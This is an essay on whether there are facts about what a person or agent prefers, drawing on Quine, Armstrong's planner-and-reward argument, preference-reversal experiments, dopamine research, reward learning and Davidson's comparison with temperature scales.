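Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, describes the account of values that comes next in the essay. People are born liking some experiences and disliking others. They learn which situations are alike, rank them by how much they liked them, and so acquire what Quine called "dispositions to discriminatory behavior". On this account there are facts about a person's values, just as there are facts about whether the person takes the red box.

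Quine added that people can come to value a means for its own sake. This change can affect what they are disposed to do, unlike potential shaping, which moves reward from a meal to the walk that leads to it but leaves dispositions the same. Suppose that walking is slightly tiring and that café X stops serving food. A hungry man who walked there only for the meal will now stay at home, whereas one who has come to enjoy the walk may still go. A man with shaped rewards will also stay at home, because shaping adds 10 when he sets out and subtracts 10 when he leaves X, so he gains nothing by going.

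The essay is best known for its complaint about the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Quine argued that a scientist can test a prediction against what happens in nature, but we can judge whether an act is right only by our moral standards themselves. This is a doubt about moral judgments, and it does not support the view that there is no fact about what people value.

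One of Quine's definitions does seem to depend on the content of a preference. He counted the value a person places on a neighbor's welfare as moral, and the value of peanut brittle as not moral. Whether a man reaches for the brittle depends on his dispositions toward physical options. But Quine defined altruistic values as those that a person attaches to other people's satisfactions, without regard to any benefit to himself. To apply this definition, we need to know what the man thinks his help is for, and this looks like a desire with content. So the essay seems to use both kinds of preference without distinguishing them.

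### A button that overrides or frees

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about unknown planners, argues for a more troubling conclusion than the one suggested by Ruth and Paul's quarrel over rabbit parts. He describes an agent, H, that can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1), while somebody else can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) repeatedly, switches to the other button whenever somebody presses X, and shuts off after a large number of turns. That is H's entire algorithm, so an observer who knows it has nothing left to learn about how H will act, but may still ask what H wants.

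Armstrong gives three natural answers. Suppose that H runs for ten turns and that someone presses X once, after the fourth.

| What H wants | What pressing X does | Turns on which H gets what it wants |
|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Overrides H, like coercive brain surgery | 4 of 10 |
| To press B(1) | Frees H, like a release from annoying social obligations | 6 of 10 |
| To press whichever button it enjoys at the time | Changes which button H enjoys | 10 of 10 |

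The third answer treats H as always fully rational. Applied to people, the same rule would imply that a victim of coercive brain surgery got what he wanted both before and after the operation. Armstrong points out that every human is physical and so open to some equivalent of X. An observer therefore needs a way to tell when somebody is being overridden, and assuming that people are always fully rational makes this impossible.

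Giving H more dispositions may not help show what it prefers. Suppose H also tries to stop anyone from reaching X. This behavior is a defense against control if H wants to press B(0), but it is part of what confines H if H wants to press B(1), as when someone brought up under strict rules punishes anybody who questions those rules.

Each of these accounts consists of a planner and a reward function that together produce exactly H's policy. If H had been built to act differently, all of them would have been wrong. So if only H's policy counts, either all of the accounts would fit or none would, whatever the physical facts had been. They therefore meet Quine's strict definition of "no fact of the matter". By Taylor's test, Quine's arguments about translation did not show that translation meets that definition.

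Armstrong concludes that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. He says his argument covers a person whom we have observed completely, "including their internal brain wiring". But the proof uses only the policy, and two machines with different wiring can have the same policy. Suppose one machine stores a number for each button and presses the button with the higher number, and X swaps the numbers. In a second machine, the numbers never change, but X triggers a clamp that forces the machine's arm to the other button. Both machines behave like H, but most of us would say that X overrides only the one with the clamp.

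*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), an earlier version of the argument, allows that we might learn more from the wiring, but only with extra assumptions. In this case, we would have to assume that the stored numbers represent what the machine wants. Someone who thinks that facts about the mind determine preferences will defend that assumption, while a defender of the no-fact view will ask what could make it true. Armstrong's argument establishes that no algorithm comes with labels for its wants and mistakes, but it leaves open whether something in the algorithm could justify adding them.

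### Preferences made up when someone asks

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt that people already have preferences that an observer could discover. On their view, people often construct a preference when asked, and the result depends on how the question is worded. The classic evidence is in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

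In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other offered a larger prize with a lower chance of winning, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, these two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

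Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price to sell it. But in the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analyzed, 127 of the 173 students (73 percent) asked more for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downward too little for the odds, but have no such starting point when choosing.

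The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result but confirmed it instead. According to *Preference Reversal*, a review by Braga (2003), their participants reversed 56 percent of their choices of the safe bet when they earned a fixed fee, and 70 percent when they played for real money.

Careless answers can produce a gap between people's choices and the prices they set, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the risky bet. They choose carelessly and pick the safe bet 40 percent of the time, but they set prices more carefully and ask a higher price for the safe bet only 10 percent of the time. An observer who compares the two rates will wrongly suspect that some people's preferences reversed between the two tasks.

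In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) calculated that how often people choose a bet and how often they ask more for it can differ by up to 50 percentage points, even if their preferences are stable and each person's errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time and asked more for it 12 percent of the time. That gap is 39 points, so the percentages alone don't rule out stable preferences.

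O'Donoghue and colleagues used data from earlier research to reanalyze 323 comparisons of choices with valuations, and another 424 in which the same people had both chosen and given valuations. In 70 to 80 percent of the comparisons, people looked more cautious when choosing, as in 1971. But even on the strictest assumptions about noise, 80 to 90 percent were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

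O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a more powerful test, which linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations. They rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the other half, depending partly on whether the lottery had two possible outcomes or three. The test assumes that tastes and errors both follow a bell curve, and it could also reject stable preferences if that assumption is false. So the way we ask about risky options probably does affect the answer, but not in the uniform way that the early experiments suggested.

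Suppose that the way we ask does affect the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a risky one three times. He had also priced the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safe one at 400 points each time. He told Lichtenstein that he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. His dispositions were regular. He would take the safe bet when asked to choose, and put a higher price on the risky one when asked for prices. Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, but nobody infers that there is no fact about its solubility. We specify the solvent, and we can likewise include the question we ask in our description of the student's situation.

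We still have to interpret his dispositions. He may prefer the safe bet but get distracted by the big prize when he sets a price. He may prefer the risky bet but lose his nerve when he has to choose. Or what he wants may change with the question. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* raises the same question about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. What justifies calling it a bias rather than an odd reward function? Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves wrote that one need not call the students' behavior irrational.

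The ambiguity remains even when a person's choices never reverse. The man who always takes cake over fruit may do so however we phrase the question, and his behavior still fits a love of cake, a hatred of it, or mere habit. Dispositions that change from one question to the next are therefore a separate problem from stable dispositions that allow several readings. Experiments can provide evidence for or against the claim that people construct their preferences, but no experiment on behavior can favor one of the readings over another, because they all predict the same results.

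### Whether the view defeats itself

One objection is that nobody could hold this view consistently. A philosopher who argues for it means something by "preference", believes her conclusion, and would prefer other people to believe it too. But if there are no facts about what people mean or want, it is hard to see what she could be telling them.

In *Interpretivism*, Byrne raises a similar problem for a theory he attributes to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. According to this theory, a person believes and wants whatever an ideal interpreter would judge that person to believe and want. But the interpreter has to make judgments, so the theory assumes that somebody already has beliefs. Byrne concludes that it can't explain what makes it true that people have beliefs. Quine would face the same problem if he had said that having a wish consists only in having others project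 one onto you, because projecting requires imagination and a purpose.

Quine's argument for indeterminacy doesn't depend on projection, which is his account of how we talk about wishes. Byrne remarks that the translator in the argument could be God. Even an all-knowing translator would face the question of whether the facts about dispositions determine what a speaker means.

Quine could also grant that he means rabbits by "rabbit". In the preface to *Word and Object* he wrote that questions about reference make sense only when we ask them about substantially our own language, "from within". A person who says "I want the café's coffee" can likewise take her words at face value, and so can an English speaker who agrees with her. The problem arises when we ask which of several schemes for turning her wants into numbers is correct, and the philosopher can deny that this question has an answer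 while still saying what she herself wants. So the objection defeats the claim that nobody wants anything, which is stronger than anything Quine held.

A more practical weakness of his double standard is that it works only as long as people agree in daily life about what someone wants. Suppose a drug changes a patient's habits, and his wife says it has overridden him while his doctor says it has freed him. Both are using ordinary language, and both may be right about his dispositions. Quine's policy lets them keep talking about what he really wants. But if no fact makes either of them right, whoever has to decide whether he stays on the drug can't do so by finding out who is right.

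## The view that facts about the mind settle what a person prefers

The wife and the doctor might both think that some fact about the patient's mind makes one of them right, even if nothing he ever does will reveal it. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected similarly to Quine's thesis in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968). He argued that every science goes beyond its data. Physicists adopt theories that the data do not prove, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky asked why only linguists were "not permitted to have a 'tentative theory'".

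Quine (1968), in *Replies*, agreed that physics and translation are alike up to a point, since in both, rival theories fit all possible observations. But he claimed that rival translation manuals would fit even "the whole truth about nature", past and future, observable or not. He thought Chomsky had missed this point rather than dismissed it.

The whole truth about nature includes every truth about speakers' brains. Quine set those truths aside with his premise that only behavior bears on translation, a premise that someone who appeals to facts about the mind would reject. He corrected Chomsky's account of the thesis, but he did not rule out that some truth about the brain favors one translation manual over others.

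Quine did not object to mental states as such. In the same set of replies, he told the philosopher Gilbert Harman that they are hypothetical states of the nervous system. He welcomed any inborn mechanism for language that Chomsky could make plausible, and called himself "as behavioristic as anyone in his right mind could be". He took a disposition to be a state of some internal mechanism, so he and Chomsky agreed that speech has inner causes. They disagreed about cases in which different mechanisms would produce the same speech.

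### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, invented a case of this kind. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modeled on Latin, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly. But in Quine's sense a rule *guides* only people who know it and can state it, so each set guides only the boys who learned it, and neither guides native speakers.

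Quine read Chomsky as taking a position in between, on which native speakers follow one system of rules without being able to state it, and a grammar that allows the same sentences by other rules is wrong. Quine asked what this could mean for a sentence with three parts, ABC, which one grammar builds by joining AB to C and another by joining A to BC. He accepted that speakers might allow some rewordings or inferences and reject others in a way that matched only one of the grammars, but he wanted linguists to state the test before they claimed that one grammar was right. Most commentators think that Chomsky answered this criticism adequately, but King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that he did not.

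A reward function can also either fit behavior or guide it, and the theorems about reward ambiguity concern only fit. If an investment fund scores every possible purchase with a written formula and buys whatever scores highest, that formula is a reward function that guides the fund in Quine's strict sense. The woman at the corner can't state any such formula. So anyone who thinks that one reward function is really hers must hold that it guides her in Chomsky's intermediate sense, and needs a way to test whether it does.

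We could ask a person what she prefers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics of Quine object that people know what they themselves mean and believe in a way that nobody else does. Perhaps they also know what they want. The hungry man can probably tell us whether he enjoys the meal or the walk to the café, which we can't learn from his choices.

Answers given as numbers are harder to interpret. Quine describes experiments by the psychologist Smith Stevens, who asked people whether one sound was twice as loud as another. Their answers were regularly related to the physical volume, but Quine could not tell what the regularity showed. The listeners might have had the same experiences and meant the same thing by "twice as loud", or they might have had different experiences and used the phrase in different ways that offset the difference. Similarly, if Ana and Ben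 both say that coffee is twice as good as tea, their wants may be equally strong, or they may differ both in their wants and in what they mean by "twice as good".

### A public word for a private want

Quine left out speakers' nerve pathways because he was studying the usage that a community teaches and corrects, and he thought looking inside the head would be "inappropriate even if feasible". This reason has some force for meaning, because if one person's use of a word differed in a way nobody else could ever detect, the difference would play no part in communication.

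Preferences don't have to be useful for communication. The woman could like the café's coffee without telling anyone, and a cat can want to go out without belonging to a community that has a word for it.

Quine's own account of the word "Ouch" separates the public word from the private state. Adults reward a child for saying "Ouch" when the child winces or takes a visible knock, and discourage the child from saying it when nothing seems wrong. Once trained, the child also says it about pains that nobody else can detect. The community decides when "Ouch" is proper, but it doesn't have to share or detect the pain. People may learn "want" in the same way, from outward signs such as reaching and asking, and then apply it to states that don't always show.

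Someone who wants to leave the woman's brain out of the question therefore can't just borrow Quine's reason for leaving the brain out of translation, and needs a reason that applies to preferences. None of this proves that a hidden fact about the woman makes one reward function hers.

### Preferences in economics

Some economists define a preference as a pattern in someone's choices, which leaves nothing further for facts about the brain to settle. Dietrich and List (2016) argue against this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. In their example, Franz leaves his office for Starbucks because he would like a coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office does not. Behaviorists think that such preferences and beliefs only redescribe what Franz does, while mentalists think that they are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either.

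Behaviorism went out of fashion in psychology and linguistics, partly because of Chomsky. He argued, among other things, that children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes we would expect if they were learning by trial and error. Behaviorism is still influential in economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). They held that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. On this view, reward functions that implied the same choices in every possible environment would be the same theory in different notations.

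Dietrich and List reply that no science fixes its evidence in advance. Physicists have found ways to detect particles that were once purely theoretical, and economists may come to use what people say, or recordings from their brains. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory of preference could still be about something other than choices, just as archaeologists use the pots and pans they dig up to form theories about how people lived. The fact that nobody can observe preferences also does not show that they do not exist.

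These replies count against the claim that a preference *must* be a summary of choices, but they give less support to the claim that the woman has a single reward function. The people who used the pots had some way of life, regardless of what archaeologists can discover about it. We can't assume in the same way that the woman has one set of reward values. A mentalist could hold that she really prefers the café to the kiosk, and that this preference explains why she walks on, while denying that it has an exact strength.

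Dietrich and List also reject the idea that economists should replace preferences with brain processes. They think of the mind as a higher level of description that can't be reduced to the physiology of the brain. If they are right, a brain recording can be evidence about what someone prefers, but we can't learn what a preference is by studying neurons alone.

### Value signals and prediction errors

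The brain contains at least two kinds of signal that look like parts of a reward calculation. In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, of monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. They used the choices to work out how much of one juice was worth a given amount of the other to each monkey. If a monkey valued one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple juice, some cells responded equally when it chose either, whichever side the juice was on. In later experiments, electrical stimulation of this area biased monkeys' choices, so the signals seem to help produce choices.

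These signals give an ordering of the options and, within one session, a rough measure of how far apart they are, but not a fixed magnitude. Padoa-Schioppa later found that the cells adapt to the range on offer, so the same increase in value changes their firing more when all the offers are small than when some are large. Calling this activity "value" also depends on an assumption about the monkey's planner. The researchers used the animals' choices to set the exchange rate between juices, then looked for cells that matched it. Someone who assumed the monkey was anti-rational could call the same activity a measure of how much it dislikes what it picks.

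The other signal involves dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to communicate. Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys and found that at first they fired when an unexpected drop of juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to come, their activity dropped at the moment when it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

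δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward for the step from s to s′, and V is the agent's estimate of the discounted total reward still to come. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. A learning program can use the error to correct V.

Since r appears in the formula, one might hope to read the reward off the dopamine. But potential shaping leaves the prediction error unchanged. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers the value of each state by its potential, so the new error is

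r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose two hungry men arrive at café X and find the kitchen closed. The first man gets a reward of 10 from eating and none from setting out. He expected 10 more and gets nothing, so his prediction error is −10. The second man got his reward of 10 when he set out and gets none from eating. He expected nothing more, but leaving hungry gives him a reward of −10, so his prediction error is also −10. A scientist who recorded only prediction errors would see the same error in both men and could not tell which of them likes to eat.

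This calculation assumes that both men's estimates are accurate. While they are still learning, their errors could differ, unless their first estimates also differed by the potential. At best, then, a complete record of prediction errors determines the sizes of rewards up to scaling and potential shaping, which is about as much as we could learn from a noisy agent's choices.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether dopamine signals a prediction error. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported experiments on mice in which dopamine release better fitted a different theory, that dopamine helps an animal learn what causes the events that matter to it.

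### Agents with a known training reward

The reward used to train an artificial agent does not settle what the agent prefers, even though engineers know that reward and can read every number in the trained network. The training reward is a fact about the agent's history. During training, a program adjusts the network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The finished network usually no longer receives the reward. It still has the dispositions that led to high rewards in training, but more than one goal could have produced them.

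Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before. In the training levels, an agent pursuing the coin would have behaved identically to one pursuing the end of the level. So an observer who assumed that the agent's goal was the training reward would have made the wrong prediction about the new levels.

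Researchers have also tried to recover the reward from a trained model and compare it with the known one. In work published in 2025, Jared Joselowitz and colleagues applied IRL to small language models they had trained to avoid toxic text. Their best inferred reward functions predicted people's preferences between texts with more than 80 percent accuracy. But they worked only from the models' outputs, so they could not determine whether anything inside the models resembles a reward function. They also found that more than one reward function fit the outputs.

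To find out what guides a network, researchers have to look inside it and intervene. One group studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They located parts of the network whose activity depended on where the cheese was, and by changing that activity they could draw the agent toward places without cheese. This comes close to the test Quine asked of Chomsky, because it shows that an internal state affects where the agent goes. The experiment identifies a target, but it does not measure how much the agent values that target or show whether the agent heads there for the sake of something else.

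Other tools turn a network's internal activity into English, often by training a language model to describe it. One tool might describe the video-game agent as "heading for the coin" and another as "heading for the place where coins are". Each tool is a kind of translation manual that pairs English sentences with internal activity instead of speech. Researchers can test these manuals more rigorously than Ruth and Paul could test theirs, because they can alter the activity and see whether the descriptions still predict what happens. But if two tools passed all of those tests and still gave conflicting descriptions, we would again face Quine's question of whether any fact makes one manual right and the other wrong.

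### What makes a signal a want

Each of these findings is about wants only if somebody has decided which signal to call the reward. The most serious objection to the view is that this decision needs a theory of what wanting is, and the recordings don't contain one. Armstrong raised the same difficulty when he argued that no algorithm comes with labels for its wants and mistakes.

Experiments on rats show that the choice matters. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve next to food unless someone feeds them. Yet they lick their lips as other rats do when a researcher puts sugar solution in their mouths. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge concluded that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting and liking. If the patient's drug strengthened one system and weakened the other, his wife and his doctor could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether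 the drug gave him more of what he really wants.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to supply the missing theory, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. It starts with commonplaces of everyday psychology, such as that injury typically causes pain and that pain typically causes people to avoid what hurt them. Replacing each mental word with a variable gives a description of a set of roles, and pain is whatever state plays the pain role. Likewise, a desire for coffee would be whatever state has the right causes and combines with beliefs to produce the right actions.

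Lewis's proposal would explain why most of us think a clamp on a machine's arm overrides the machine. The stored numbers play something like the role of a desire, and the clamp stops them from having their usual effect. But everyday psychology is imprecise, and several states, or several assignments of beliefs and desires, might play the roles about equally well. Lewis and Donald Davidson hoped that decision theory would make the roles precise enough to leave one answer. If a person's preferences obey certain rules, a *representation theorem* shows that we can calculate probabilities and utilities from them, and these would be the person's beliefs and desires.

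Hattiangadi and Stefánsson test this hope by imagining a woman called Karla and an interpreter who knows every physical truth but nothing yet about what she thinks. They argue that each existing theorem has at least one of three flaws: it fails to rule out incompatible accounts of Karla, it imposes rules that no real person obeys, or it requires information about her mind that the interpreter doesn't yet have.

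Lewis and Davidson relied on a theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which allows incompatible accounts of a person's beliefs and desires. Its theorem generally fixes only the product of a possibility's probability and desirability. Suppose Karla has applied for jobs in two cities, and exactly one of three things will happen.

| What happens | Probability and desirability, first account | Probability and desirability, second account | Product on both |
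|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the London job | 0.3 and 4 | 0.4 and 3 | 1.2 |
| She gets the Copenhagen job | 0.4 and −3 | 0.3 and −4 | −1.2 |
| She gets neither | 0.3 and 0 | 0.3 and 0 | 0 |

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of getting one or another of several outcomes is the sum of each outcome's probability times its desirability, divided by the sum of their probabilities. The desirability of "London or neither" is therefore 1.2/0.6 = 2 on the first account and 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7, on the second. Both accounts rank it below the London job and above getting neither. They also rank every other combination the same way, so both fit all of Karla's preferences. But she thinks Copenhagen is more likely than London on the first account and less likely on the second.

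We could remove this ambiguity by assuming that there is no limit to how good things could get for Karla, but it is hard to see why she would need unlimited desires to have any desires at all. Other theories remove it by making different assumptions. Leonard Savage's theory requires her to have preferences about actions that lead to the same result whatever happens. If she thinks that a meteorite might wipe out humanity, such an action would have to lead to the same result whether humanity is wiped out or lasts another 200,000 years, and nobody can take an action like that.

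James Joyce's theory starts from Karla's judgments about which things are more likely, but these are part of what the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between "if" sentences, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no such choice shows which of the two "if" sentences she would rather have true.

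Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that Karla has determinate beliefs and desires. They conclude that an interpreter can't use existing theorems to get from the physical facts to the right account of them. They think the prospects for a future theory that could do this are bleak, but they do not claim that it is impossible.

Their interpreter also works from physical facts to Karla's choices, and from her choices to her mind. Someone who thinks the brain settles what she prefers might skip her choices and look in her brain for separate states that play the roles of expecting the London job and wanting it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it implausible that an interpreter could identify beliefs and desires this way without already knowing something about what her states represent. They do not prove that it is impossible, but nobody has yet done it for a human being.

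Facts about the mind could also settle what people want even if physical facts do not. Some philosophers think that what a person believes and wants depends partly on what their experiences are like, and that physical facts do not determine those experiences. A man who enjoys his meal would then differ from a man who enjoys only setting out for it, even if their choices and prediction errors were the same. An observer who knew every physical fact about the two men might be unable to tell which was which.

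## The view that only what all fitting accounts share is real

Before looking for the difference between a man who enjoys his meal and a man who enjoys only setting out for it, we could ask whether these are two descriptions of the same man. Air at the freezing point of water is 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. Nobody asks which number is the real one, or concludes that the air has no temperature because the numbers differ. Davidson argued in *What is Present to the Mind* that rival interpretations of a speaker differ in much the same way.

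Davidson thought that an interpreter uses her own sentences to keep track of what other people mean and think, as we use numbers to keep track of heat, and that more than one set of sentences can do this. Looking for a fact about the speaker that picks out one set is like thinking that a yardstick has one property when it is a yard long and another when it is 36 inches long. Some things do stay the same from one scale to another, and Davidson wrote in another essay that "the invariant is the fact of the matter". For example, a box that weighs twice as much as another must get twice the number in both pounds and kilograms.

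Davidson applied the idea to wants as well. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes a passage in which Davidson says that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly describe how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 describe it equally well. We get the new numbers by multiplying the old ones by 15 and subtracting 32, and the middle option is still halfway between the other two. The lowest option now has a negative value, but on this view the minus sign doesn't represent anything about the person. Pietroski adds that the lack of a single correct temperature scale doesn't imply that there is no fact about the temperature.

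People who hold this view and people who think there is no fact about what someone prefers can agree that nothing singles out one reward function as the woman's own, but they draw different conclusions from it. According to Davidson, adequate interpretations of a speaker are no more incompatible than weights in pounds and kilograms, so all of them are right, and what they share is a fact about the speaker.

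The view requires us to keep to one scheme at a time. Celsius and Fahrenheit both work, but a cook who follows a Celsius recipe on an oven marked in Fahrenheit will cook the food at the wrong temperature. Similarly, an interpreter who took the names from one translation manual and the predicates from another would turn many of a speaker's true sentences into false ones.

### Ambiguity tolerance

Researchers in reward learning use a similar idea, in a form that lets them calculate which differences matter. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function f, which takes an agent's reward function and returns the data that an observer would get. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and then no amount of data from that source will separate them. They treat a use of the reward function, such as working out the best policy, as another function,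 g. The evidence is good enough for the use if

whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), it is also true that g(R₁) = g(R₂).

*Ambiguity tolerance* is the degree to which a use of a reward function gives the same result for all the reward functions that fit the evidence. When the condition above holds, the use tolerates all the ambiguity the evidence leaves.

Suppose two engineers each build a robot to choose a café for the hungry man. One engineer uses a reward function on which he enjoys the meal, and the other uses a shaped version on which he enjoys setting out. Shaping doesn't change any choices, so both robots send him to café X. For choosing a policy, the two reward functions differ only in notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

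Skalse and colleagues find that most of the usual sources of evidence about rewards are sufficient for this purpose, as long as the environment stays the same. A surprising exception is a person's error-free answers about which of two things she likes better. An observer with only these answers may know too little to choose for her. Suppose Ana says she likes an almond croissant better than a roll and a roll better than a plain croissant. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit her answers, and so do 10, 6 and 0. A surprise bag that is equally likely to contain either croissant is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, so we should buy her the bag if the roll is worth 4 and the roll if it is worth 6. We could have learned the roll's value from noisy answers, just as we can from noisy choices.

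The next table applies the condition to four uses of a reward function.

| Use | Scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best policy in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Choosing the best policy after the odds change | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the answer |
| Working out which steps the agent finds rewarding | Harmless | Can change the answer | Can change the answer |
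| Adding two people's totals to choose between options, at the same odds | Can change the answer | Harmless | Harmless |

No single row of the table is enough to show that two fitting accounts differ only in notation, because a difference that is harmless for one use may decide the answer for another. Celsius and Fahrenheit, by contrast, differ only in notation, since either scale can be used for anything the other can.

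### When the unshared part matters

Davidson's comparison works well for "gavagai", but the main objection to applying it to rewards is that reward functions that fit the same behavior can lead to different choices when circumstances change. A trader who relies on Ruth's manual and one who relies on Paul's will buy the same animals at the same price, because they use the manuals only to translate whole sentences, and the manuals agree on those. Ana and Ben both bought the surprise bag while the odds were even, but chose differently when the baker changed them. Their reward functions therefore differed in more than notation, and someone who ignored the difference when buying Ben's breakfast would have chosen the wrong one.

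A defender of the view can answer that the observer stopped too early. Davidson supposed that "all possible observations have been made", and these include what Ben would do at other odds. The classes that Skalse and colleagues define depend on the source of evidence, so they mark the limits of what an observer can learn from that source, not the limits of what is true of the agent.

The view is plausible only if the accounts we compare fit everything a person would be disposed to do, and not just what someone has observed, as the woman at the corner shows. Her walking on fits café and kiosk rewards of 5 and 3, but also −1 and −2. The fitting reward functions share only the claim that walking on is at least as good for her as stopping. It would be rash to conclude that there is no fact about whether she likes coffee. If the city opened a path that avoided both the café and the kiosk, and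 using it was worth 0 to her, she would still go to the café if her rewards were 5 and 3, but would take the path if they were −1 and −2.

This answer deals with Ana and Ben, but not with cases where the planner is unknown. If we count every pair of planner and reward function that fits the man who always takes cake, the pairs share only his policy. The view then leaves him with dispositions and no wants, which is what people who deny that there are facts about preference already claimed. To conclude that he wants anything, we have to exclude some planners beforehand. We can't choose which ones by asking what the fitting accounts share, because we don't know which accounts to compare until we have excluded them.

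Perhaps "he hates cake and always takes what he hates" is only a roundabout way to say that he loves cake. On the temperature scale that Anders Celsius first proposed, water boiled at 0 degrees and froze at 100, so anyone who wanted a warmer room had to aim for a lower number. A helper who thinks the man hates cake could likewise serve him well by aiming for the lowest reward. But people infer someone's reward function in order to raise the reward, and a helper who had that aim and thought he hated cake would serve him fruit. The two accounts differ only in notation if the helper reverses her aim along with the sign of the reward, which is Davidson's condition about keeping to one scheme. She can't learn from the man's behavior which aim goes with which account.

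Whether a person is making a mistake also depends on which planner is attributed to him, and temperature scales have no obvious counterpart to this. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about truth, and considers whether each has an equivalent in measurement. Davidson gave an example of the second kind. He often called things green that other people called blue. Either he was wrong about their color or he used the words a little differently, and he thought there might be no way to decide. Some of his remarks were false on the first account but true on the second, whereas converting a correct reading from Fahrenheit to Celsius never makes it incorrect. Davidson still thought that the states of mind behind his remarks were real, since he knew what he thought on either account, but someone deciding whether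 to correct a mistake needs to know whether there is one.

### A difference nobody could detect

The table's last row concerns decisions that affect more than one person. A parent, a judge or a government often has to ask whether one person would gain more from something than another would lose. List applies Quine's argument directly to this question. He takes utility to be a form of welfare that only the person who has it can experience, though it may show in their choices and other outward signs. Economists have mostly denied that we can compare utility across people.

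List quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind". Jevons observed that one person's mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another's. If everything affected her that much more, her feelings would keep the same proportions to one another, she would make the same choices, and we would never discover the difference.

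Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses a small decision of this kind that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described. Adam and his sister Eve must have the same soup for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. They agree to have the chowder.

To see what could go wrong, we can put invented numbers on their preferences, with no lunch worth 0 to each of them. On a *mild* account of Eve, chowder is worth 4 to her and tomato soup is worth 6. On an *intense* account, every value is ten times as large.

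| | Adam | Eve, mild account | Eve, intense account | Total with mild Eve | Total with intense Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clam chowder | 9 | 4 | 40 | 13 | 49 |
| Tomato soup | 1 | 6 | 60 | 7 | 61 |

Eve makes the same choices on both accounts, even between gambles. She prefers tomato soup to chowder, and chowder to no lunch. She is also indifferent between chowder and a two-thirds chance of tomato soup with a one-third chance of no lunch, because two thirds of 6 is 4 on the mild account and two thirds of 60 is 40 on the intense one. But chowder has the larger total if Eve is mild, and tomato soup does if she is intense.

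List considers the possible evidence from weakest to strongest. If we know only how each person ranks the options, we may replace a person's utilities with any others in the same order, so Eve's 4 and 6 could become 4 and 600. If we also know how each person ranks gambles, the relative spacing of that person's utilities is fixed, and we may only multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant, as Davidson did when he turned 1, 2 and 3 into −17, −2 and 13. But we may still do this to Eve's utilities without changing Adam's.

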